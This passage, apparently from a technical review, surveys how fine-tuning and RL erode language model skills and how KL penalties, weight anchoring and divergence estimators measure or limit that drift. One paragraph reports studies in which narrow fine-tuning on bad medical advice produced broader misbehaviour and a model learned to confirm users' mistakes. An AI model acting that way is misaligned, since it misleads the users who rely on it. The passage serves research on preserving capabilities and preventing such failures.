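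In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model choose about 8% of the tokens for a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The small model recovered most of the large one's reasoning ability. Since the models differ in size, the result is better evidence of how much a stronger model can help than of the effects of fine-tuning.

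### Lost skills

These experiments study performance gains from fine-tuning, nearly all of them in mathematics. Meng and colleagues also found sparse changes on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but they ran their swaps only on AIME. Their reverse swaps removed a skill that RL had added, rather than restoring an old skill that training had damaged. A direct test of forgetting would insert base-model tokens into a fine-tuned model's answers on a task where it had become worse.

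Two related studies combine the models to get the benefits of both. Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, trained a router that calls the fine-tuned model only for tokens that seem to need its specialist knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model beat the base model by 7.21% after SFT on 1,000 examples, and the combination beat it by 10.62%. The combination also scored higher than the base model on MMLU. The router may leave nearly all of MMLU to the base model, so this result doesn't show that a few tokens cause forgetting. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) alternates longer segments from pretrained and aligned models to try to regain creativity and calibration. Combinations of models beat the individual models on 16 of 18 tasks.

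Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models on English descriptions of meals to estimate their nutritional content. Fine-tuning reduced the share of answers in the right language from 77.3% to 1.9% when the descriptions were in other languages. Manipulating individual tokens did not reduce this forgetting. But when the original model received the fine-tuned model's complete answer as context and wrote a new one, the share rose to 73.7%, and most of the improvement in nutrition estimates remained. The language test was crude, since it looked for English phrases such as "contributes about".

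A fixed preference for certain words doesn't explain most of the damage either, at least in the 14 pairs of models that Yang (2026) examined in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*. Fine-tuning or further pretraining had made these models worse at predicting web text. Giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty undid less than 10% of the damage. Also adjusting the temperature, which makes all the probabilities more or less even, raised the figure to at most 36%. These corrections are the same in every context, so they don't test whether swapping tokens at a few chosen positions would work better.

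Forgetting may still start from a small share of the training data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at tokens in SFT answers to which the base model gave a low probability while giving another token a high one. When it excluded tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy from the training loss, forgetting on its benchmarks nearly disappeared. The changes that such training tokens cause in the model's answers may be much more widespread, as changes were in the SFT model of Meng and colleagues.

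## Trials of KL penalties as a way to preserve capabilities

A developer can test a KL penalty by training the same model with and without it and comparing the two versions on tasks the training did not target. In the trials so far, the usual penalty, computed on the training prompts, has not reliably preserved performance on such tasks. Penalties computed on other prompts have often worked better.

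### Pretraining data and a larger β in InstructGPT

In an early trial, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using RLHF with a KL penalty (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). The resulting InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including translation from French and the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*.

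Ouyang and colleagues first tried a stronger penalty, raising β from 0.02 to as much as 2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward fell considerably, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results.

Mixing some of the original pretraining text into each update worked better than the KL penalty. At a suitable weight, it restored both scores with little loss of reward. The penalty had covered only the instructions used in RL, while the pretraining text covered far more subjects. But the two methods also used different loss functions, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the choice of text.

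### The usual penalty on the training prompts

*Retaining by Doing* compares GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) to GRPO without one. The experiments used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three training tasks: following instructions (IFEval), exam questions (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown. After training on one task, each model was tested on the other two, as well as on MATH and two safety datasets.

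The penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. The table gives results for the larger model of each family, in percentage points. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy on the training task and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Training task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
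| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

*Retaining by Doing* attributes RL's better retention to training on the current model's own answers. SFT on answers that the original model generated before training still caused heavy forgetting. When two Qwen models instead generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT on those answers caused little or no forgetting and reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT.

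The result for the KL penalty is weaker evidence because GRPO's drop was at most 0.2 points in five of the six rows, so there was almost nothing for the penalty to prevent. The sixth row, Llama on IFEval, belongs to the only group of runs in which the penalty made a difference. A β of 0.05 is also too small to guarantee anything.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more severe forgetting in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images and text, on five visual tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make the skills easier to retain.

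Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.04 to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy at the end of the task sequence from 48.5% to 52.2%, but lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's from 44.3% to 42.3%. The smaller model had learned less with the penalty in the first place, averaging 48.8% right after training on each task, compared with 55.9% without it.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention, but their figures do show less forgetting with it. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points with the penalty and about 11 points without it, at both sizes. This difference may be partly because the penalised models had learned less and so had less to forget.

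Average scores can also hide what a penalty does. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single visual task and measured the largest relative fall in score on any of ten other benchmarks. In 20 of 68 runs, the average score rose or fell by less than 5%, while the score on at least one benchmark fell by more than 20%. The table compares GRPO with and without a KL penalty on the training prompts. The Qwen runs without the penalty also had no weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

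| Model and training task | Largest fall, no penalty | Largest fall, KL penalty | Target accuracy, no penalty | Target accuracy, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, medical questions | 67.4% | 36.0% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, puzzles | 26.9% | 28.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, puzzles | 28.2% | 9.6% | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| InternVL3.5 1B, medical questions | 56.6% | 25.6% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
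| Gemma 4 E2B, medical questions | 13.4% | 52.7% | 79.1% | 73.5% |

The penalty substantially reduced the largest loss in three cases, made almost no difference in one and coincided with a much larger loss in another. Each figure comes from one run, and Kumar and colleagues did not tune β for InternVL or Gemma, so a better setting might have helped. Still, a developer could not have predicted which result they would get.

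### A penalty on a few hundred alignment examples

The KL penalty can be computed on prompts other than the training prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used it this way to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions by applying the penalty to about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

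Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered the share of acceptable answers to general questions. Giving the examples more weight raised this share, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, as did DPO with pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. No method removed the trade-off, though longer training with the KL penalty reduced it further.

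A reader of the post asked why KL and data mixing should differ so much. If the base model wrote the example answers, SFT on them has the same gradient on average as a forward-KL penalty, because

KL(π₀‖π) = −E[ln π(y | x)] + a constant, with y drawn from π₀

With 300 fixed answers, however, SFT can memorise the exact wording, and Azarbal and colleagues found that mixed training overfitted to the examples. If the answers came from a source other than the original model, SFT would also pull the model away from its original behaviour. A KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, so it carries more information than a fixed answer about what the model would otherwise have said.

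Mixing a more diverse safety dataset into the training data worked better than mixing in the original one. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which users proposed only correct answers. The model became better at mathematics but also more willing to confirm users' mistakes. The KL penalty looked promising here too, although results varied widely across six training seeds. Only examples about greatest common divisors, not those from more distant subjects, stopped the model from confirming mistakes on such problems.

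### Protecting earlier tasks without their data

A developer who trains a model on several tasks in turn may no longer have the data for the earlier ones. Luo and colleagues start from the guarantee such a developer would want. For an earlier task with a reward range of R and answers of up to T tokens,

|change in average reward| ≤ R · √(T · D / 2)

Here D is the average forward KL per token between the old model and the new one, measured on answers the old model writes to prompts from the earlier task. The formula combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule, so D must again be tiny when answers are long.

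A standard KL penalty instead measures divergence on the current task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that this can protect an earlier task only if the two tasks have similar prompts. They are right about what the penalty can guarantee, as the example of the lost French answers showed. In practice, the penalty can still give some protection because the tasks share weights, which may be why it reduced forgetting in their runs.

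Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), limits changes to the weights instead of the outputs. It works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without a penalty.
2. In each block of weights, mark the ones that moved most. The share is 10% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.5% for the larger ones.
3. On the next task, penalise any movement of the marked weights from their values at the start of that task.
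4. Afterwards, add the weights that moved most in this task to the marked set, and continue.

The method rests on an approximation. If the weights have moved only slightly, the KL divergence on the earlier task is about

½ Σ Fₖ · (change in weight k)²

plus terms that involve pairs of weights, which the method ignores. Fₖ, the *Fisher information* of weight k, is the average squared rate at which a sampled token's log-probability changes with that weight. Calculating it would take the old data. But RL also makes larger updates to weights that strongly affect the outputs, so Luo and colleagues use past movement to decide which weights have a high Fisher information.

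The paper proves that the expected squared movement of a weight is its Fisher information times a coefficient that differs between weights. So ranking weights by movement gives the same order as ranking them by Fisher information only if this coefficient doesn't vary too much. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This could weaken the link between movement and Fisher information.

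The experiments provide better support. Luo and colleagues added CPO to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes probability ratios over whole answers. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks.

| Model size | GSPO, right after each task | GSPO, at the end | CPO, right after each task | CPO, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 64.7% | 49.9% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| 4 billion | 70.1% | 55.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
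| 8 billion | 69.4% | 55.6% | 69.2% | 67.5% |

CPO prevented most of the forgetting in the two larger models while reducing learning very little, but the smallest model still lost 11.5 points. CPO also kept the KL divergence on the earlier tasks much lower than GSPO did. The choice of which weights to protect mattered, since protecting randomly chosen weights in the 4-billion-parameter model gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%.

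The results also depended on the form of the penalty. CPO penalizes the absolute change in each marked weight, which keeps most of them close to their old values. A penalty on the squared change is nearly zero for very small changes, so many weights moved a little, and final accuracy was 57.4%.

On 11 benchmarks outside the training sequence, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% before training and 64.3% after CPO. But its score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, a larger drop than with GSPO.

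The main comparison shows that CPO works in these sequences. It did not include a KL penalty on the earlier tasks' own prompts, so it doesn't directly test whether moving the penalty there would have worked as well.

### Random text as anchors

A developer usually also wants to preserve skills the model learned in pretraining, but cannot collect prompts for all of them. Kumar and colleagues tried random text instead, in a method called Content-Free Anchoring. It uses 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with each token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The original model computes its next-token predictions for these sequences once, before training. During RL, a penalty keeps the current model's predictions on the same sequences close to the original ones.

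Each token has an *embedding*, a vector that represents it inside the model. The penalty is the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings of the next token, rather than a KL divergence. Replacing a word with a near-synonym therefore adds little to the penalty. Positions where the original model split most of its probability among a few tokens get more weight.

The researchers compared random anchors with *curated anchors*, which are real images and prompts from public datasets in five areas. The table gives the largest relative drop on any of the ten benchmarks, with accuracy on the training task in brackets.

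| Model and training task | GSPO | Curated anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, navigation | 27.9% (78.7%) | 14.1% (85.7%) | 3.5% (87.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, medical questions | 49.9% (99.0%) | 8.2% (96.2%) | 0.3% (98.5%) |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, puzzles | 39.8% (87.0%) | 20.2% (82.5%) | 9.1% (90.8%) |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, puzzles | 38.9% (95.0%) | 7.1% (90.3%) | 4.4% (93.0%) |

Across three tasks and three model sizes, no fall with random anchors exceeded 9.1%, and target accuracy changed little or improved. Repeating the navigation experiment with two more seeds gave nearly the same result. The anchors also cut the largest loss from SFT on medical questions from 78.8% to 9.1%, while target accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.5%. They added about 11% to GSPO's time per training step.

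Kumar and colleagues also adapted CPO to training on a single task by dividing each run into three segments. CPO's largest losses were 23.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model, on navigation, and 64.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. This is a hard test for CPO, because a single run has no earlier fine-tuning from which to identify the weights that matter.

Whether random anchors do better than curated ones depends on how many are used. With 320 anchors in the navigation experiment, the largest fall was 14.6% for random anchors and 9.3% for curated ones. With 2,560, it was 3.3% for random anchors and 13.3% for curated ones. The curated results did not follow a steady trend, with a fall of 25.5% at 640 anchors, so these single runs can't show exactly how many anchors are needed for random ones to overtake curated ones.

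On six other benchmarks, the largest drop was 7.4% with random anchors (on a text-recognition test) and 29.9% with curated anchors (on a test of locating items on a screen). The model with curated anchors had begun to reason step by step where a short answer was enough, and the length limit cut off some of its answers.

Text-only models had less to gain, because RL alone caused little forgetting in them. Across four small models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters or a comparably small design, the largest fall on any benchmark was 7.2%, and random anchors reduced it to 1.7%. The method may therefore matter more for models that process images, at least on tasks like these.

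### How drift on anchors relates to drift on a capability

Random text can protect a skill only if changes that damage the skill also affect the model's predictions on the text. Kumar and colleagues express this with a *transfer coefficient*, κ. Consider every direction in which training can move the weights. For each one, divide the average squared change in outputs on the skill's prompts by the same average on the anchors. The largest ratio is κ, and for small changes

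drift on the skill's prompts ≤ κ · drift on the anchors

The drift uses the same embedding distance as the penalty. The overlap in Awasthi and colleagues' spillover theorem gives a lower limit on how much a change spreads to other inputs, whereas κ gives an upper limit.

**Example.** Take a linear model with two weights. The anchors are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the skill uses the input (0.6, 0.8). Moving the weights by a and b changes the skill's output by 0.6a + 0.8b. The average squared change on the anchors is 0.5a² + 0.125b². The largest possible ratio is

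κ = 0.6²/0.5 + 0.8²/0.125 = 5.84

If the average squared change on the anchors is 0.01, the squared change on the skill is at most 0.058. Without the second anchor, training can move the second weight freely, which changes the skill's output but not the output on the remaining anchor. No finite multiple of the anchor drift bounds the squared change on the skill in that case, so κ is infinite.

The same gap can occur in a vision-language model. The random anchors contain only text, so they never pass through the *vision encoder*, the part that processes images. If training changed only the vision encoder, the penalty would stay at zero even if the model lost its ability to read charts. The good results on image benchmarks suggest that most of the damage in these runs did not arise this way.

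Curated anchors have a similar weakness. They can give a small κ for skills that resemble the curated data and an infinite κ for other skills. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choosing anchors by content can improve on random anchors by at most a limited factor. They also prove that random anchors can't remove all interference when the new task conflicts with an old skill. For example, training a text model on arithmetic with redefined operators lowered its score on school mathematics from 25.5% to 13.8%. A penalty would need relevant examples to separate the old rules from the new ones.

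To calculate κ for a particular run, a developer needs prompts for the skill in question and the directions in which the weights moved. Those directions are known only after training, so the result serves more as a check afterward than as a guarantee beforehand. A low anchor penalty alone is not enough, because κ may be large.

Unlike Pinsker's inequality, even a small κ does not limit how much accuracy can change. Suppose the original model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and the fine-tuned model does the same with C and D. If the midpoint between the embeddings of A and B is also the midpoint between those of C and D, the average embedding is the same and the penalty is zero. But TV is 1, so accuracy can change completely. Kumar and colleagues expect such cases to matter little in practice, since the embeddings also shape the model's predictions.

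The inequality is also an approximation that becomes less reliable as the weights move further. Within about 120 steps of a 600-step navigation run, the weights had left the region where the theory guarantees a good approximation. Even so, the approximation underestimated the actual anchor penalty by only about 5% in that run.

### The choice of prompts, β and direction

The choice of prompts seems to matter most. Kumar and colleagues also tried KL penalties on anchors in the navigation experiment with the 2-billion-parameter model. "Weighted" means positions where the original model split its probability between a few tokens counted for more.

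| Penalty | Text used for the penalty | Largest fall | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.9% | 78.7% |
| KL | Training prompts | 33.2% | 75.7% |
| KL | Curated anchors | 15.3% | 82.9% |
| KL | Random anchors | 14.5% | 84.2% |
| Weighted KL | Curated anchors | 15.0% | 88.8% |
| Weighted KL | Random anchors | 5.8% | 91.9% |
| Weighted embedding distance | Curated anchors | 14.1% | 85.7% |
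| Weighted embedding distance | Random anchors | 3.5% | 87.0% |

Moving the KL penalty from the training prompts to either kind of anchor cut the largest loss by more than half and raised target accuracy by at least seven points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the penalty on training prompts used GRPO and the anchor methods built on GSPO. Weighting helped a lot with random anchors. The embedding distance did slightly better than weighted KL on the largest loss, but the difference is within the benchmarks' sampling error, and weighted KL had higher target accuracy.

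Anchors can be expected to reduce target performance less, because a penalty on the training prompts opposes the intended gain along with any side effects, while a penalty on other text opposes the gain only where it depends on weight changes that also affect outputs on that text. When this overlap is strong, as in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments with medical advice, the developer still faces a trade-off.

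β determines how strongly the penalty acts, but raising it can't make up for badly chosen prompts. In InstructGPT, a hundredfold increase reduced the reward without fully restoring the lost skills. On a suitable set of prompts, β still has to be large enough to have an effect, and developers have to tune it.

None of these trials changed only the direction of the KL divergence. The direction should matter little while the model stays close to the base model, because forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. After a larger change, forward KL penalizes the model more heavily than reverse KL does for no longer giving its old answers, which may make it better suited to preventing forgetting. Testing this would require training one model with each direction on the same prompts and adjusting β so that both learn the new task equally well.

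## Measuring the side effects of a fine-tune in practice

A developer who can run both models can estimate the KL divergence and the TV between them from a sample of answers. This takes no correct answers and no grader. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the prompts. Draw a random sample from each subject that matters, including subjects the fine-tuning did not target.
2. Sample an answer to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 1 and up to the end marker.
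3. Run both models on each prompt and answer, and add up the log-probabilities that each model gives to the answer's tokens.
4. Subtract the base model's total from the fine-tuned model's. The result is the log-ratio ℓ = ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].
5. Average ℓ over the answers to estimate reverse KL, and average max(0, 1 − e^(−ℓ)) to estimate TV.
6. Multiply the TV by the width of a score's range. This is the most that the average score can have changed on these prompts.
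7. Report the results with their sampling error, for each subject as well as overall.

*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training includes a few lines of code for steps 2 to 4. To estimate forward KL, the evaluator samples from the base model and swaps the two models' roles.

### Three estimators of KL

The average of ℓ is the plain estimator of reverse KL. It is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Individual log-ratios are often negative, so with few samples the average can be negative too.

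Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, calls this estimator k1 and compares it with two others. With r = π₀(y | x) / π(y | x), so that ℓ = −ln r, they are

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

k2 is never negative and is nearly right when the models are close, because KL is then approximately half the average squared log-ratio. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r − 1 over the fine-tuned model's answers is zero, so k3 stays unbiased, and since ln r is at most r − 1, it can't be negative.

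Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives each estimator's bias and single-sample standard deviation as multiples of the true KL. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the number of samples needed to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true KL.

| True KL (nats) | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
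| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | about 200 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | never, because of the bias |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 | about 290 |

k3 looks like the best choice here, but it can fail on whole answers from a language model. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and estimated the KL divergence from the original model. With one answer per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been far more likely under the original model. For such an answer r is enormous, and a few of them dominate the average.

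The paper's own estimator uses the sampled answers only as contexts. At each position it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then adds these up over the answer. It is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, which would otherwise take about twice as many samples to reach. It needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, which a developer with both sets of weights has anyway.

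### Wrong gradients in training

Training software uses the same estimators for the KL penalty, but an estimator that gives the right value can still push the model in the wrong direction. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's own answers, so changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the model gives it. A program that treats the estimate as a loss and differentiates it accounts only for the change in the log-ratios.

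Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analyzed the case where the outcome is a single draw, such as one token. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of forward KL. Over longer answers, a token-by-token penalty also doesn't account for how early tokens change the contexts of all later ones, and therefore their divergences.

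*A Comedy of Estimators* tested the effects of a KL penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with the penalty's weight β between 0.05 and 1. The penalty can be added to the reward, where the program treats it as a fixed number, or to the loss, where the program differentiates it.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient for reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
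| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Wrong, but close to a forward-KL penalty on each token | Stable |

At β = 0.05, the Qwen model averaged 52.9% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on, with k1 in the reward, and 44.2% with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gap was smaller in the sciences (66.1% to 63.8%) and larger on the MATH500 test (48.1% to 41.9%). These comparisons fix β but not the KL that training reached. Lowering β also improved the results with either estimator, so some of the gap may come from k1 acting as a weaker penalty.

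Even if two papers both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05", their models may have been trained with different penalties. This is another reason to measure the finished model's divergence from the original.

### Rounding errors and truncated sampling

When two models are almost identical, their KL divergence is a tiny difference between much larger numbers, and rounding error can exceed it. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on 8.5 million inputs. For common one-dimensional distributions in 32-bit arithmetic, more than 85% of the results near 10⁻⁷ nats were off by at least 1%. In 16-bit arithmetic, errors were as common near 10⁻³ nats. A ten-point guarantee for a 4,096-token answer requires 0.000005 nats per token, which is far too small to calculate accurately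 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Users usually replace negative results with zero, but this leaves the wrong positive values in place. Higher precision in the final step doesn't fully help either, because the probabilities that go into it are already rounded. Yang and colleagues instead start from the logits and write the divergence as a sum of terms that can't be negative:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ Q(v) [ρ ln ρ − ρ + 1], where ρ = P(v)/Q(v)

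This is the same device that makes k3 non-negative. For identical logits, every term is exactly zero. A student model started as an exact copy of its teacher and was trained only to match it. With the standard function, the student drifted until the two disagreed on up to 97% of their top predictions, but it did not drift with the repaired function.

The logits must also be precise. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes that logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change only in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, and recommends computing the output layer in 32 bits.

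Truncated sampling causes a different problem. Suppose a program uses top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.9. The base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.85 and 0.15. Truncation removes the second token from the base model's distribution but not from the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model then sometimes produces a token that the truncated base model never produces, so the reverse KL between the truncated distributions is infinite, even though it is only 0.027 nats between the full distributions.

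Sampling with truncation and then scoring with the full probabilities also gives wrong estimates. If top-p is 0.8 in this example, every sample is the first token, and k1 is −0.079 however many samples the evaluator draws. k3 is 0.003, which looks plausible but is also wrong. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution that supplies the probabilities.

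An evaluator can avoid both problems by sampling without truncation. If users will get truncated sampling, it is better to apply the same truncation to both models, in sampling and in scoring, and estimate TV, which is always finite. In the example, TV is 0.15 with truncation at 0.9 and 0.07 without it.

### Estimating TV without Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality is useful when only the KL divergence is known. An evaluator who has both models' probabilities for each answer can estimate TV directly. TV is the total increase in probability over the answers that became more likely, so

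TV(π, π₀) = Σ max(0, π(y) − π₀(y)) = E_π[max(0, 1 − π₀(y)/π(y))]

In the earlier example with three answers, each sampled C contributes 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and each A or B contributes nothing. C comes up 20% of the time, so the average is 0.1, which is the exact TV distance. Pinsker's inequality gave an upper bound of 0.154.

Every sample contributes a number between 0 and 1, so *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard limit on the error of an average of bounded numbers, applies. With n independent samples, the estimate is within

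√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the true value with at least 95% confidence. For n = 1,000 this is 0.043. One answer to each of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts meets the condition. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts do not, because answers to the same prompt tend to have changed by similar amounts.

A rare answer can add an arbitrarily large amount to KL, because its log-ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives some answer with probability 0.0001 and the base model gives it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This answer adds about 0.1 nats to the reverse KL but only 0.0001 to TV, and a sample of 1,000 answers from the fine-tuned model has a 90% chance of missing it.

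For long answers, the direct estimate may still be close to 1 because the true distance is close to 1, and a better estimator would not lower it. An answer with a log-ratio of 5 nats contributes 0.993, and a 1,000-token answer reaches 5 nats if each token has become 0.5% more likely. If the divergence comes from many small, independent changes, the log-ratio is approximately normally distributed, and KL determines TV. Over 4,096 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 nats per token gives a TV of 0.35, 0.001 nats gives 0.85, and 0.01 nats gives more than 0.9999.

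On long texts, ordinary fine-tunes probably diverge too far from the base model for Pinsker's inequality to give a useful bound. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages averaging 972 bytes. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte, or about 270 nats per passage. This estimate comes from existing text rather than the models' own answers, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly, but it is more than a hundred times the 2 nats at which the bound becomes vacuous. If TV is near 1, the evaluator can instead compare just the part of the answer that matters, such as the final number, or use a benchmark.

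### Comparison with a benchmark

A benchmark of 1,000 questions measures accuracy to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a change of at most 3 points only if the KL divergence is no more than 2 × 0.03², or just under 0.002 nats per answer. For a 1,000-token answer, this is less than 0.000002 nats per token.

The benchmark does even better if both models answer the same questions, because only questions on which they differ add to the error. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, use the terms *drops* and *leapfrogs* for what Harmon calls forgetting and backward transfer. For a test of N questions scored right or wrong,

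change in score = (leapfrogs − drops) / N

With 25 leapfrogs and 30 drops in 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 0.5 points, with an error of about 1.5 points.

The TV estimate is less precise than the accuracy benchmark, which measures only accuracy, but it covers every bounded score. Its error with 1,000 answers is up to 4.3 points. If the estimated TV is 0.02, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence, after allowing for sampling error, that no score between 0 and 1 has changed by more than about 6 points on average over this kind of prompt.

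When the total-variation distance is small, the evaluator can rule out many kinds of large side effects at once. If it is large, the evaluator has to test particular skills to find out whether the model got better or worse at them.

### Comparing quantised models with their originals

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Developers want the compressed model to behave like the original, so they often report the KL divergence between the two, usually per token and on the same fixed text.

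Felicio tested how well the average TV per token predicts how often a model's most probable token changes. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, the share of positions where that token changed was close to the average TV per token, with a median ratio of 1.05. For example, if the average TV is 0.05 per token, the most probable token changes at about 5% of positions.

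KL was less reliable when the figures came from different texts. For pairs of altered models measured on different originals and texts, the model with more changed choices had the lower KL in 10.8% of cases and the lower TV in 1.3%. Within one original and one text, the order by KL was wrong in only 0.2% of cases. Felicio attributes the difference mainly to averaging. A few tokens account for most of the divergence on school mathematics, while it is spread more evenly on ordinary prose, so the same mean KL corresponds to fewer changed choices in mathematics.

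The ratio near 1 is an empirical finding, since a small TV does not guarantee that few greedy choices change. It also applies to changes that resemble random noise in the logits, whereas fine-tuning pushes the logits in particular directions. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, so it is better to count the changed choices directly when comparing fine-tuned models.

In *speculative decoding*, a small draft model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them, which speeds up generation without changing the large model's output distribution. With sampling, the probability of acceptance is exactly 1 − TV. With greedy decoding this is only an approximation, but in Felicio's tests on serving software, TV predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL's error was 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also uses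 TV as its main measure for quantised models, because TV can be read as the share of probability that has moved.

None of these measures shows whether a changed choice does harm. Two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced about the same KL and the same rate of changed choices on school mathematics, but one lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues found the same limitation in 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, higher KL was associated with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. The researchers set the cutoff for this group where the correlation stopped being significant, which partly explains why they found no significant correlation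 within it. Their test on single prompts provides better evidence. When only one of two Qwen versions solved a programming problem, it was the version with the lower KL on that prompt 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. KL did track the combined number of drops and leapfrogs, but it poorly predicted which was more common.

### Detecting changes in served models

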